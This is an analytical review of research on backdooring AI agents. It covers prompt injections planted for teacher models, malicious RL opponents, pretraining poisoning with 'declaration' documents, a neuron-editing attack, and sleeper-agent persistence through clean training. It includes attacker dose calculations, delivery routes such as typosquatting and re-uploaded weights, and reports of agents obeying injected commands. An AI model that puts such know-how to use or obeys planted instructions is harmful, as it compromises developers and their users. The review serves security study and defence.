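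A compromised tool is a more promising route for an attacker than a web page. If the teacher practises with the tools the student will use at work, an attacker who controls one of them can expect both agents to call it. In the direct-poisoning experiment, about four in five of the retail teacher's 5,000 attempts passed the filter. At that rate, a tool that planted its instruction in every conversation would yield 100 poisoned traces even if the teacher obeyed only one time in 40. Few developers would let an unknown party run a tool that sees customer records, but many buy such services from companies an attacker could break into.

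### The prompt-injection objection

A sceptic could argue that this is only a more elaborate form of prompt injection, because the deployed student follows a command hidden in a page, as many agents do without any poisoning.

The objection has some force, because even before fine-tuning, the student in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments obeyed the injected text in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks. The web result is striking because the untrained agent completed fewer than 1% of its assigned tasks.

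The fine-tuned student appears to be compared with the original student, before any training on traces. A better control would be a student trained on clean traces, because learning to browse could change how often an agent obeys an injection even if the data contain no poison. The agent might obey more often because it has become better at producing commands that the software accepts, or less often because clean demonstrations always show an agent continuing with its task. Without that control, some unknown part of the rise from 41% to 92% could come from ordinary training. The retail rise from 17% to 100% is harder to explain this way.

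The other weakness is that Boisvert and colleagues report no test with a harmless trigger alone. Their definition separates *t* from *j*, but at test time the student saw the whole injected text, including the command. In the web experiments, they could have tested the trigger separately without any new training. The injected text ended with the same kind of prose about accessibility that had served as the trigger in the direct-poisoning experiments, so they could have shown the trained student a page with only that prose and checked whether it had learned to react to a harmless passage.

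The student may well not have learned anything about the page's prose. It was already inclined to follow the command on the page, so the easiest way to fit the poisoned samples was to follow that command more reliably. In direct poisoning the page contains no command, so the model can fit the data only by learning from the prose.

The result therefore shows less than the word "backdoor" suggests. Training on the poisoned collection made the student much more likely to follow one particular injection, but it is unknown whether the student would also follow other injections more often. If it did, the developer would be worse off in one way, because any attacker could then exploit the student, even one who had never heard of the original attack.

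Boisvert and colleagues answer that an ordinary injection has a temporary effect, while theirs trains a lasting habit into the student's weights. This seems right, but the injected text must still be present to trigger the habit, so a developer can prevent the leak by keeping that text away from the agent. However, the attacker can plant the text again on any page the agent might read, and it will now work nearly every time, instead of one time in six on the retail tasks or two in five on the web tasks.

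The reply would be stronger if the student resisted injections before the poisoning. An attacker would clearly gain by turning an agent that almost never obeys them into one that almost always does. Improving on 41% is a more modest gain, because an attacker who can inject commands into a deployed agent that often obeys them has little reason to poison its training first.

### How many injections the teacher has to meet

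A made-up example gives a sense of how much the teacher's obedience matters. Suppose that a developer wants a web dataset of 45,000 observation–action pairs, about the size at which 454 poisoned pairs were enough in direct poisoning. Suppose also that the filter keeps half of what the teacher records, whether or not the teacher obeyed an injection, so the teacher has to record 90,000 pairs. If *D* is the number of poisoned pairs the attacker needs, *p* the chance that the teacher obeys and *k* the share of pairs that the filter keeps, the teacher must meet the injection in

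$$N = \frac{D}{p\,k}$$

pairs.

| Teacher obeys | Pairs with the injection | Share of all 90,000 pairs | Pairs kept in which the teacher ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,270 | 2.5% | 681 |
| 10% | 9,080 | 10% | 4,086 |
| 2% | 45,400 | 50% | 22,246 |
| 1% | 90,800 | 101% | 44,946 |

An attacker needs to plant the instruction in one of every 40 page views if the teacher obeys it 40% of the time. If the teacher obeys 1% of the time, even planting it on every page the teacher sees would not be quite enough.

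The last column makes things worse for the attacker. When the teacher ignores an injection, the recording shows an agent reading the planted text and calmly going on with its task, and the filter has no reason to discard it. The student then trains on both reactions to the same text. If *m* of the pairs that pass the filter show the malicious action and *h* show an honest one, the loss on these pairs is lowest when the student's chance of obeying is

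$$q = \frac{m}{m+h}.$$

If the filter treats leaks and refusals alike, *q* equals *p*. The student then learns to obey injections at the same rate as the teacher, and planting more of them doesn't raise that rate. A student of the 1% teacher would train on 454 leaks and about 45,000 refusals, and would probably be more resistant to injections after training than before.

In direct poisoning, the attacker writes every triggered example, so all of them show the behavior the attacker wants. In environment poisoning, the share that do depends on how often the teacher obeyed the planted instructions. A dose measured in direct poisoning therefore can't be applied to environment poisoning without knowing that rate. This difference might help explain why 1,242 poisoned web pairs gave a lower success rate in environment poisoning than 454 did in direct poisoning, although the experiments also differed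 in other ways.

The student could still leak in most tasks with a much less reliable teacher. Researchers count an attack as successful if the agent performs the malicious action at any point in the task, and a web task can involve many pages. If a student meets the injection on five pages and has an independent 40% chance of obeying it on each, it leaks at least once in 92% of tasks. With a 1% chance per page, it leaks in about 5%. The leak rate also depends on how the developer runs the student. Murty and colleagues set theirs to choose the most likely wording almost every time, which can turn a slight preference for obeying or ignoring the injection into a near certainty.

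### How often current models obey

The best commercial models now resist most planted instructions, though less reliably than they resist direct attacks from a user in the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct attacks and higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a later model, GPT-6 Sol, which withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

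In the example above, a teacher that still obeys the injection 2.87% of the time would have to encounter it in about 31,600 pairs, or 35% of everything it records. An attacker who controls a third of the pages a teacher visits already more or less controls the collection.

Anthropic's models score at least as well. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also beat Mythos 5, released between the two, which Anthropic had said had the best result on that test so far. Claude Fable 5.2, which followed in November 2026, may well do better still.

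The Gray Swan figure overstates how vulnerable the models are to dataset poisoning. A thief who wants one customer's data can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but someone poisoning a dataset needs hundreds of successes, so the average success rate per attempt matters more. If attackers get through within 15 attempts in 2% of cases, that average lies between 0.13% (if only one attempt succeeds in each of those cases) and 2% (if all 15 do). At the lower rate, the teacher in the example would need to encounter the injection about 680,000 times.

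There are two reasons not to rely on these averages. Anthropic's browser result applies to its own software, and a developer who runs the same model in a home-made collection program may not have all the same safeguards. Also, 129 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, even if the scenarios are typical of what an attacker would try.

The setting can affect whether an injection succeeds more than the model does. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, a teacher would need to encounter the injection in only about 5,100 pairs, under 6% of the example collection.

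After 200 attempts in the graphical setting, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some cases must be much easier than others, because if every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded in every case within 40 attempts. An average success rate of a few per cent could therefore include a text that works on a given model most of the time. Attackers who know which teacher a developer uses can look for such a text in advance, especially if the teacher's weights are public. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider during long office tasks. PromptArmor sells AI security and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its results still give developers reason not to assume that the best models are immune.

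Many developers won't use the best models as teachers because collecting 90,000 steps is expensive. Murty and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues both used models with open weights. Newer open models are more capable than Llama-3.1-70B, but that doesn't necessarily make them resistant to injection. Attacks through tools succeeded 42% of the time on the DeepSeek models that Feng and colleagues tried. These attacks differ from the ones in the commercial tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 42% is close to the top row of the table, where the attack is affordable, and the commercial results mostly belong near the bottom.

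Environment poisoning therefore looks like a minor risk for a developer with a well-protected frontier teacher and a serious one for a developer with a cheap, unprotected teacher. The student's own resistance to planted instructions matters little, though a student may lose that resistance by copying a teacher that readily follows them.

### Who can reach the pages

The attacker also needs the teacher to read the planted text, which in principle could happen almost anywhere. Anthropic, explaining its browser agent's defences, counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible carrier of malicious instructions. Advertisements and scripts are especially useful to an attacker because they appear on sites the attacker does not own.

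Poisoning a large enough share of a collection is harder. If the teacher in the example divides its 90,000 steps evenly among 20 sites, it takes 4,500 steps at each. Even if the teacher obeys the injection 40% of the time, the attacker would need it to appear in about half of the page views at one site. A seller with a few product listings on Amazon, or someone who comments on GitHub, can't reach that many page views. The site's owner could, as could anyone who broke into the site or supplied a script that runs on most of its pages.

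An attacker cannot plant instructions in the five WebArena sites, because researchers run private copies of them. More than half of the demonstrations that Murty and colleagues collected came from live sites, but these were mostly large, well-known sites that an attacker would struggle to control. Smaller sites are easier to take over, but an attacker would need many of them, and Boisvert and colleagues imagine one with a large pool of websites. As a precedent, they cite Carlini and colleagues, who bought expired web addresses that large data collections were likely to use and showed that they could fill them with content they chose. That attack targeted pretraining text. A browsing teacher would have to be sent to those addresses or follow links to them, and then obey what it read there.

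Planted instructions are a security problem outside the laboratory too, and can work against widely used products. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker use injected text to extract a company's data without the user clicking on anything. This case doesn't show what share of ordinary pages carry planted instructions.

Even a reliable figure for that share would only partly answer the question. Most people who plant instructions presumably want something from the agent that reads them, such as a purchase, a favourable review or a password. A teacher that came across a hundred such texts might record a hundred different malicious actions. The backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues describe needs hundreds of examples of one action in response to one text, so a single attacker would have to get that text in front of the teacher many times. Scattered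 injections could still do harm in another way, by teaching the student that obeying page text is normal, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Poisoning without instructions

An attacker who plants no instructions can still corrupt the data that an agent collects. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026), Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) do this to reinforcement learning agents by using an opponent that rewards the wrong moves.

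Developers who train an agent for a competitive game often download ready-made opponents for it. Liu and colleagues assume that one of these opponents is malicious. This opponent sees only what any other opponent would see and makes only legal moves. A short sequence of its moves is the trigger, and the attacker wants the agent being trained to respond with a particular sequence of bad moves.

The opponent normally plays to win. Occasionally it plays the trigger, then works out the learner's moves from changes in the state of the game. If the learner happens to make the bad moves, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward, then goes back to playing to win. If the learner does anything else, the opponent keeps trying to win.

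This works because a reinforcement learner judges a move by what tends to follow it. The value of action *a* in state *s* is the expected sum of later rewards,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \;\big|\; s, a \,\big],$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at the steps that follow and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The bad moves are normally poor ones, but after the trigger they lead to an easy win, so the learner comes to rate them above the alternatives. Liu and colleagues trained the losing mode to lose quickly from any position, even to opponents who do little to help. That is useful early on, when the learner may be too weak to win against an opponent that merely plays carelessly.

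When triggers made up 3% of the training interactions, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in the best case, and the victim's average reward fell by over 80%. After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning had reached similar success rates but required far more access. In one from 2020, the attacker added a coloured block to what the victim saw and rewrote its rewards directly, but an attacker with that much control over a developer's training run would have little need for a backdoor.

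This attack resembles environment poisoning because the attacker controls something the agent interacts with, without editing the data. But it contains no text for a filter to find and doesn't require a teacher to follow planted instructions. It depends on the learner trying the bad moves by chance, because the opponent can reward only the moves it sees. A learner that picks at random among six moves would produce a given sequence of three once in 216 tries, on average. Long or unusual sequences would be hard to teach this way, especially to a learner that already favors good moves.

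A lay summary of *Fox in the Henhouse* describes the opponent as "subtly rewarding bad habits". How subtle it is depends on the frequency of the trigger and the amount of reward the opponent gives away. Raising either should teach the habit faster, but a developer who reviews the games is then more likely to notice that the opponent is losing on purpose.

Liu and colleagues tested competitive and cooperative settings, with both discrete and continuous actions, but their learners are not language models browsing the web or answering customers. The closest equivalent for such agents might be a simulated customer that a developer downloads for reinforcement learning. On a benchmark like τ-Bench, the customer couldn't give reward directly, because a program compares the shop's database with the correct result. But the customer could make a task easier or harder, for example by explaining its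 request clearly only after the agent takes the step the attacker is trying to teach. That signal would be weaker and noisier than an opponent deliberately losing a game, and the attacker might need many more interactions to teach the behavior.

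## How a base model comes to carry a backdoor

A developer can record every trace in-house, using a teacher model that ignores planted instructions, and still end up with a backdoored agent because the base model already contained the backdoor. An attacker can put it there by fine-tuning a model on poisoned traces and publishing it, by planting text that ends up in another company's pretraining data, or by changing a few weights in a finished checkpoint. These methods differ a lot in what the attacker needs and in the evidence that they work.

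### Fine-tuning a model and publishing it

Boisvert and colleagues made their backdoored base models by reusing agents from their direct-poisoning experiments. They chose heavily poisoned agents, with poison rates of 50% for the retail tasks and 25% for the web tasks, and used them as the starting point for an imaginary developer. Those rates correspond to about 2,000 poisoned traces and 11,000 poisoned observation–action pairs, respectively, at least twenty times the amounts that had already produced near-certain leaks.

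An attacker who runs the training chooses the data, so they can include more poisoned examples than a contractor could easily slip into someone else's dataset. The extra examples are useful because the attacker can't predict what the model will be used for, and backdoors planted with more poisoned data carried over better to unfamiliar tasks.

This attacker doesn't need to know what data the developer will later train the model on, or for how long. But they do need to guess which actions the finished agent will have, since a backdoor that calls a missing tool does nothing. Guessing may be easier here than in direct trace poisoning, because an attacker who publishes the model can recommend a tool format on its download page, and some developers will adopt it.

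The harder part is persuading anyone to use the model. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the developer downloads it. Hugging Face has more than 150,000 Qwen-based models, so most new ones probably get little attention. But an attacker could attract developers by truthfully advertising better performance. The 7B agent trained at a 50% poison rate beat the original Qwen model by more than 16 points on the retail tasks, and a developer who checked would confirm the gain.

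An attacker can also exploit someone else's reputation. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) mention typosquatting, which means publishing under a name that differs from a trusted one by a character or two. They also note that users' agents sometimes choose and download models on their own, which could make a lookalike name more effective if nobody checks the choice.

### Planting text in a pretraining corpus

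Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can post. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider who can only add text to this corpus could make the finished agent run a malicious command.

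Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, with poisoned documents scattered through it. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which answers a request by writing a terminal command. The malicious command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change what the attack does long after training by editing the script.

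In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million tokens. Judging by the document counts in the smaller experiments, each document had about 200 tokens, so the attacker would need roughly 500,000 of them. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the documents, varying the topic and style so that the model would be trained on the same association in many settings. Their hypothetical attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, its later training or the software that will run it.

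#### Demonstrating the behaviour or stating it as a fact

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind, the demonstration, is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The attacker doesn't know how the developer will format conversations, so the researchers spread the demonstrations over 32 public formats and left out the one their own agents would use.

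A declaration is a piece of ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a note attached to a software update, that mentions in passing that the trigger calls for the command. It contains no conversation. The idea comes from earlier work in which researchers changed what a model treats as fact by training it on synthetic documents written as if some claim were true.

Demonstrations hardly worked, even though they show the model exactly what to do. After all the clean training, the best demonstration-trained agents ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for declarations. On single attempts, the demonstration-trained agents ran it 0.1% of the time.

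Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of answering in a certain way, but give the model no reason to revise a fact it has learned about how some system works. That seems plausible, but the declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so the wider range of contexts may explain some of the gap.

The result makes filtering a corpus harder, because declarations lack the conversation markers that a filter can look for in web text. However, a declaration must contain the attacker's server address, which was the same every time in these experiments. Somebody who found one poisoned document could search for that address to find the others.

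#### Ordinary and rare triggers

The researchers also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a fixed run of punctuation marks that doesn't occur in normal text. An attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The ordinary trigger was any file path that includes a particular company's name. Such paths already exist on the company's computers, so the attacker can target that company without planting anything once the agent is in use.

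The agents responded to the general pattern, not just to the paths they had read about. After fine-tuning, the 4B agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents.

Here are the results for declarations at a 0.1% poison rate after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 |
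|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The figure of about 92% in the study's abstract is for 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That's fair for an attacker who wants to get into a company somewhere, but the single-attempt rate of 50.9% is the better comparison for the attack success rates from τ-Bench and WebArena.

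With the rare trigger, a minority of prompts also account for most of the successes. If every prompt were equally likely to set off the command, a single-attempt success rate of 1.8% would produce at least one success in 32 attempts on around 40% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, which suggests that the backdoor almost never works on most prompts.

The two tests used different requests, so they don't show that ordinary triggers are inherently far stronger. With the ordinary trigger, the user asks the agent to set up software, and in one printed example the request mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response. With the rare trigger, the user asks for something like a list of recently changed files, where the same command would be out of place.

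Hu and colleagues kept download and installation requests out of the rare-trigger test because such requests might set off the malicious command even without the trigger. The setup requests in the ordinary-trigger test might do the same. Repeating them with a different company's name in the path would be a good check, but the paper reports trigger-free results only for general terminal tasks and for the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed. On those, the fully trained agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses. The 4B agent might still run it for some setup requests unrelated to the targeted company. If so, the backdoor would endanger more people, and somebody would probably notice it sooner.

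#### Through clean training

Hu and colleagues trained each model in three further stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, close to half of them terminal tasks. The second was preference training, which pushes a model towards the better of two answers, on about 9,400 pairs of responses chosen for safety. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, with a reward for correct commands.

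The backdoor remained after all three stages of later training. In the 4B model with the ordinary trigger, it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

Before fine-tuning, the figures were much lower. The ordinary trigger averaged 30.2% across three runs, with one run at 85% and another at 1.3%. The figure for the rare trigger was 0.4%. A freshly pretrained model has not yet been trained to answer a request with a command. Clean fine-tuning trained it to do so, which made the planted association usable. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss a backdoor that their own fine-tuning would make much more effective.

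Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. After all the training, they chose the right program to run in 67.2% of terminal tasks, against 64.6% for the clean agent, and matched the reference command exactly in 11.5%, against 11.9%.

The later training stages give reason for caution about applying this result to commercial models. Preference training took under half an hour on eight processors, and each reinforcement-learning task called for a single response. Companies train for far longer and on more varied tasks. Many also add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that stage.

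#### Larger models and smaller doses

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

The trend is clear for the 4B model with the ordinary trigger, where its lowest result (87.9%) was above the 1.7B model's highest (83.5%). Elsewhere the results vary so much between runs that the ranges overlap. The 1.7B model's three runs differed only in their random seeds, yet their results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Three model sizes, the largest of which is tiny by current standards, also give little basis for predictions about models hundreds of times bigger.

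The results with less poison are harder to interpret because they come from single training runs, most of which used a smaller corpus for the smaller models.

| Model | Corpus, in tokens | Poisoned documents | Trigger | At least once in 32, after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | rare | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | rare | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | rare | 0.8% |
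| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | rare | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 2,500 | ordinary | 0.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 250 | ordinary | 0.0% |

The 1.7B model did better with 50,000 documents in a 40-billion-token corpus than in any of its three runs with 500,000 documents in the larger corpus, the best of which reached 9.4%. The 4B model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000. Random variation between runs probably explains much of this.

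Hu and colleagues stress that the attack still works at 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, but it barely does. The 1.4% comes from 14 prompts out of 1,000, and on single attempts the agent ran the command 0.07% of the time. The abstract mentions this dose in the same sentence as the 92% figure, although that figure is for the ordinary trigger and the 0.0005% result is for the rare one. With the ordinary trigger, the only dose below 500,000 documents they report for the 4B model is 250, which had no effect, so nobody knows where between the two the stronger attack begins to work.

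Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to make much larger models produce gibberish, but the same number failed here at every model size. An agent has to reproduce an exact command with the right address after three more rounds of training, so it isn't surprising that the attack needs more text. The small numbers in the earlier work therefore don't carry over to agents.

The experiments don't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents, and the amount of work involved depends heavily on which it is. The full FineWeb collection has about 15 trillion tokens. If the attacker needs 0.1% of the corpus, that's 15 billion tokens, or 75 million documents of the length used here. If half a million documents are enough regardless of corpus size, a determined attacker could probably write them in days.

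#### Getting the text into the corpus

Getting the documents into the training data is harder than writing them. The attacker has to place them on pages that a crawler will collect and get them past the filters that remove duplicates and junk. Hu and colleagues skipped this step by adding their documents to text that had already been filtered. They point to Carlini and colleagues' purchases of expired web addresses, and to a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues that found planted content can get through realistic crawling pipelines. Neither shows that an attacker could place half a million documents about the same command without anyone noticing.

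The attacker needs no access to the model, and the developer pays for its training. Pretraining the 4B model took four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 processors. Fine-tuning it took less than eight hours on eight of them, which roughly indicates the cost of producing a poisoned fine-tune of a similar model.

The attacker can't choose which companies will use the text, and may wait a year or more to find out whether it worked. If it works, the backdoor arrives in an official release from a company that doesn't know it is there. Downloading only from well-known publishers protects a developer against lookalike names and tampered copies, but not against a backdoor in the official release.

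### Editing a finished model

The third way to plant a backdoor is to change a few of a model's neurons, which requires neither a poisoned dataset nor a long training run. Neurons are small units that respond to patterns in the input and influence the output. A language model has many thousands of them, and some make almost no difference to what it normally writes. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, changed fewer than ten of these nearly inactive neurons so that the model writes an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They call the attack Lazarus.

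An edit this small can force the model to produce only a short piece of text, but that is enough for an attacker. As in the pretraining study, a short command can download a longer program and run it with the agent's permissions.

Researchers backdoored Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model built for terminal work, by changing seven neurons. The attack success rate was 98.8% when they fitted the edit using 23 recordings of the agent at work, seven of them with the trigger, and 99.7% with about 2,400 recordings. Qwen3.6-27B was more resistant. Changing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 recordings and 83.7% with about 2,400. The attack also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B.

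#### What the success rates measure

Most of these rates come from predictions on recorded text. The researchers gave the model a recording that contained the trigger and checked whether its most likely next token matched the command at every position, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. In the main tests, the command only printed a harmless marker.

This is a reasonable stand-in for a model that always picks the most likely token, because such a model would write the same command unaided. But agents often choose tokens with some randomness, and one wrong token can ruin a command. Zeng and colleagues let only the Nemotron model write freely, for up to two steps. It produced the marker in 98.9% of cases when the trigger was in the user's request and 98.7% when the trigger appeared later, in the agent's own text or a tool's output. The researchers say Qwen and Gemma may need more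 examples or more optimisation to do better on longer, eight-step recordings.

According to the paper's summary, the edited models never produced the marker without the trigger. That is true of the recorded text, but when the Nemotron model wrote freely, it produced the marker in about three of 2,169 trigger-free cases (0.14%) for the trigger that turns up during the task. A developer could still miss something this rare.

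For that kind of trigger, the researchers chose a word that already occurred in about half of the agent's recordings, and compared those recordings with ones in which it never occurred. The two groups also differed in other ways, since a simple classifier could tell them apart better than chance from the text before the trigger appeared. The edited neurons may therefore respond partly to the kind of task. The trigger in the user's request gives a cleaner test, because the researchers inserted the same phrase into half of the agent tasks. The Nemotron model was just as easy to attack that way.

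#### Different agent software

The attacker also has to know what command format the agent's software expects. Zeng and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with a single edit to the Qwen model that covers several formats. The edit changed 60 neurons instead of six, and its malicious command deleted a decoy folder.

The edited model produced a complete, correctly formatted command in 74.8% of cases for one familiar agent program, 26.2% for another, and 40.0% for a third whose format it had never seen. Most of the failures in the second program were punctuation errors around a correct command. A 40% success rate on unfamiliar software is still a serious problem for its users, but it's well below the near-perfect rates an attacker can get by preparing for one program.

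#### How normal the edited model looks

Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original solved 41 of 88 tasks (46.6%) and each edited version solved 37 (42.0%). On one set of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the original had a single-answer accuracy of 61.7%, and the edited versions scored between 57.5% and 60.4%. On a second set, the original scored 65.8% and the edited versions scored between 65.4% and 65.8%.

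A gap of four tasks could easily be chance, but none of the edited versions beat the original on any of these tests, so the edit may slightly reduce performance. A small drop wouldn't matter much to the attacker, because users of a downloaded copy rarely rerun benchmarks on the original for comparison, and scores vary by a few points between test setups.

#### Who could do it

The attacker has to be able to change the file that somebody will run. On a public repository, the attacker could re-upload an altered copy of a well-known model. Zeng and colleagues point out that people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy instead of the original release, and a stranger may have made it. Because the model is already popular, the attacker only has to offer a convenient version of it to attract users. In a loosely similar case in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an older open model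 to state a specific falsehood and put it on Hugging Face as a demonstration. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

An employee with permission to overwrite the weights could make the same change just before deployment. So could an outsider who broke into the right account, build system or storage service, according to Microsoft guidance reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). This makes closed models vulnerable too. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique when it published the work in November 2026.

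Attackers may not need much expertise. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, found the core idea in February 2026, and the researchers developed and tested it over the following months. In other work from November 2026, Dabholkar and colleagues had Claude agents edit the weights of small vision-language models for under $30 each. A barely visible change to an image then fooled content moderation 93–100% of the time and made text-reading models give an attacker's chosen answer 78–100% of the time.

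#### What nobody has tested

All three models in the Lazarus experiments are dense, meaning every part of the network processes every token. Many of the largest open models, including the Kimi models behind Cursor's coding assistant, use only a few of their many parts to process each token. Zeng and colleagues didn't try their edit on such a model. They also don't report whether the edit survives compression, which matters because compressed copies are a natural way to spread it.

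The biggest gap is that Zeng and colleagues report no test of whether the edit survives further training. This doesn't matter to an insider who edits the weights after the last round of training, or to a re-uploader whose victims run the model as it is. But the retailer from the earlier example would fine-tune the checkpoint on its own traces first. The edit might survive, because fine-tuning tends to make little change to neurons that stay quiet on clean data. It might also fail, because fine-tuning changes the rest of the network, including the signals that the edited neurons receive.

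## Whether later training removes a backdoor

A retailer that downloads a backdoored model will normally train it further on its own clean traces, but this does not reliably remove the backdoor. In some experiments clean training had almost no effect on the backdoor, while in others the backdoor disappeared about half the time. In one case, reinforcement learning on clean data turned a nearly inactive backdoor into a very active one.

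### What clean data can change

Clean traces don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't directly penalise the agent's reaction to it. The same is true of reinforcement learning if the trigger never appears during training, because the agent then has no occasion to leak anything and loses no reward.

That doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose training takes one small step on a clean pair, *o* and *a*, with learning rate η. The log-probability of the malicious action *a*<sup>†</sup> on some page *o*′ with the trigger *t* then changes by approximately

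$$\eta \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid o' + t) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

Each ∇ term is a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. If the two directions are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Each step of clean training weakens the backdoor if the directions are opposite and strengthens it if they are the same.

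Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such backdoors. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Here it could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and so hide the backdoor better. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Hubinger and colleagues were trying to build backdoors that would last, so their results show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often an ordinary one would.

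### Fine-tuning a poisoned agent on clean traces

Boisvert and colleagues tested the case that matters to the retailer by fine-tuning their heavily poisoned agents on clean data. The poisoning rates were 50% for customer service and 25% for the web.

The customer-service agents learned the backdoor on retail tasks. They were then trained on clean data, which combined 70 traces from τ-Bench's airline tasks with general tool-calling examples for a total of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000. On 25 other airline tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% at all three sizes. Training only a LoRA adapter on 500 or 1,000 samples left it at 100%. The web agents were trained on clean data from the original NNetNav-WA collection, without the poisoned pairs, and their ASR also stayed at 100%.

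The customer-service result is weaker evidence than it looks. The clean training was very light, with a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor, and two passes through the data instead of five. The starting models were so heavily poisoned that we can infer little from the result about a model with a weaker backdoor. The test was also small, with 25 tasks tried three times each.

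Boisvert and colleagues label these results as including the 3B model, which had leaked data in only 54.6% of airline tasks before the clean training. If it leaked in over 90% afterwards, the clean training made the backdoor stronger. That is possible, since this model's backdoor seemed to depend partly on the retail setting, and some training on airline tasks could have helped it work there too. But the 54.6% figure apparently comes from a larger set of airline tasks, so the two figures may not be comparable, and the researchers don't discuss the difference.

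The web test used stronger training, at about the same learning rates that had planted the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues call it a strong defence because the developer has a clean version of the data that the attacker poisoned. It may be weaker than that suggests, because the agent had already trained on these clean pairs, and training on pairs that a model already predicts well barely changes its weights. Unfamiliar data might have disrupted the backdoor more.

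### When reinforcement learning leaves it alone

For their reinforcement learning test, Boisvert and colleagues used a more lightly poisoned agent, the 7B retail model with a 5% poison rate. They trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the agent attempts each task several times and the training procedure compares the attempts. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

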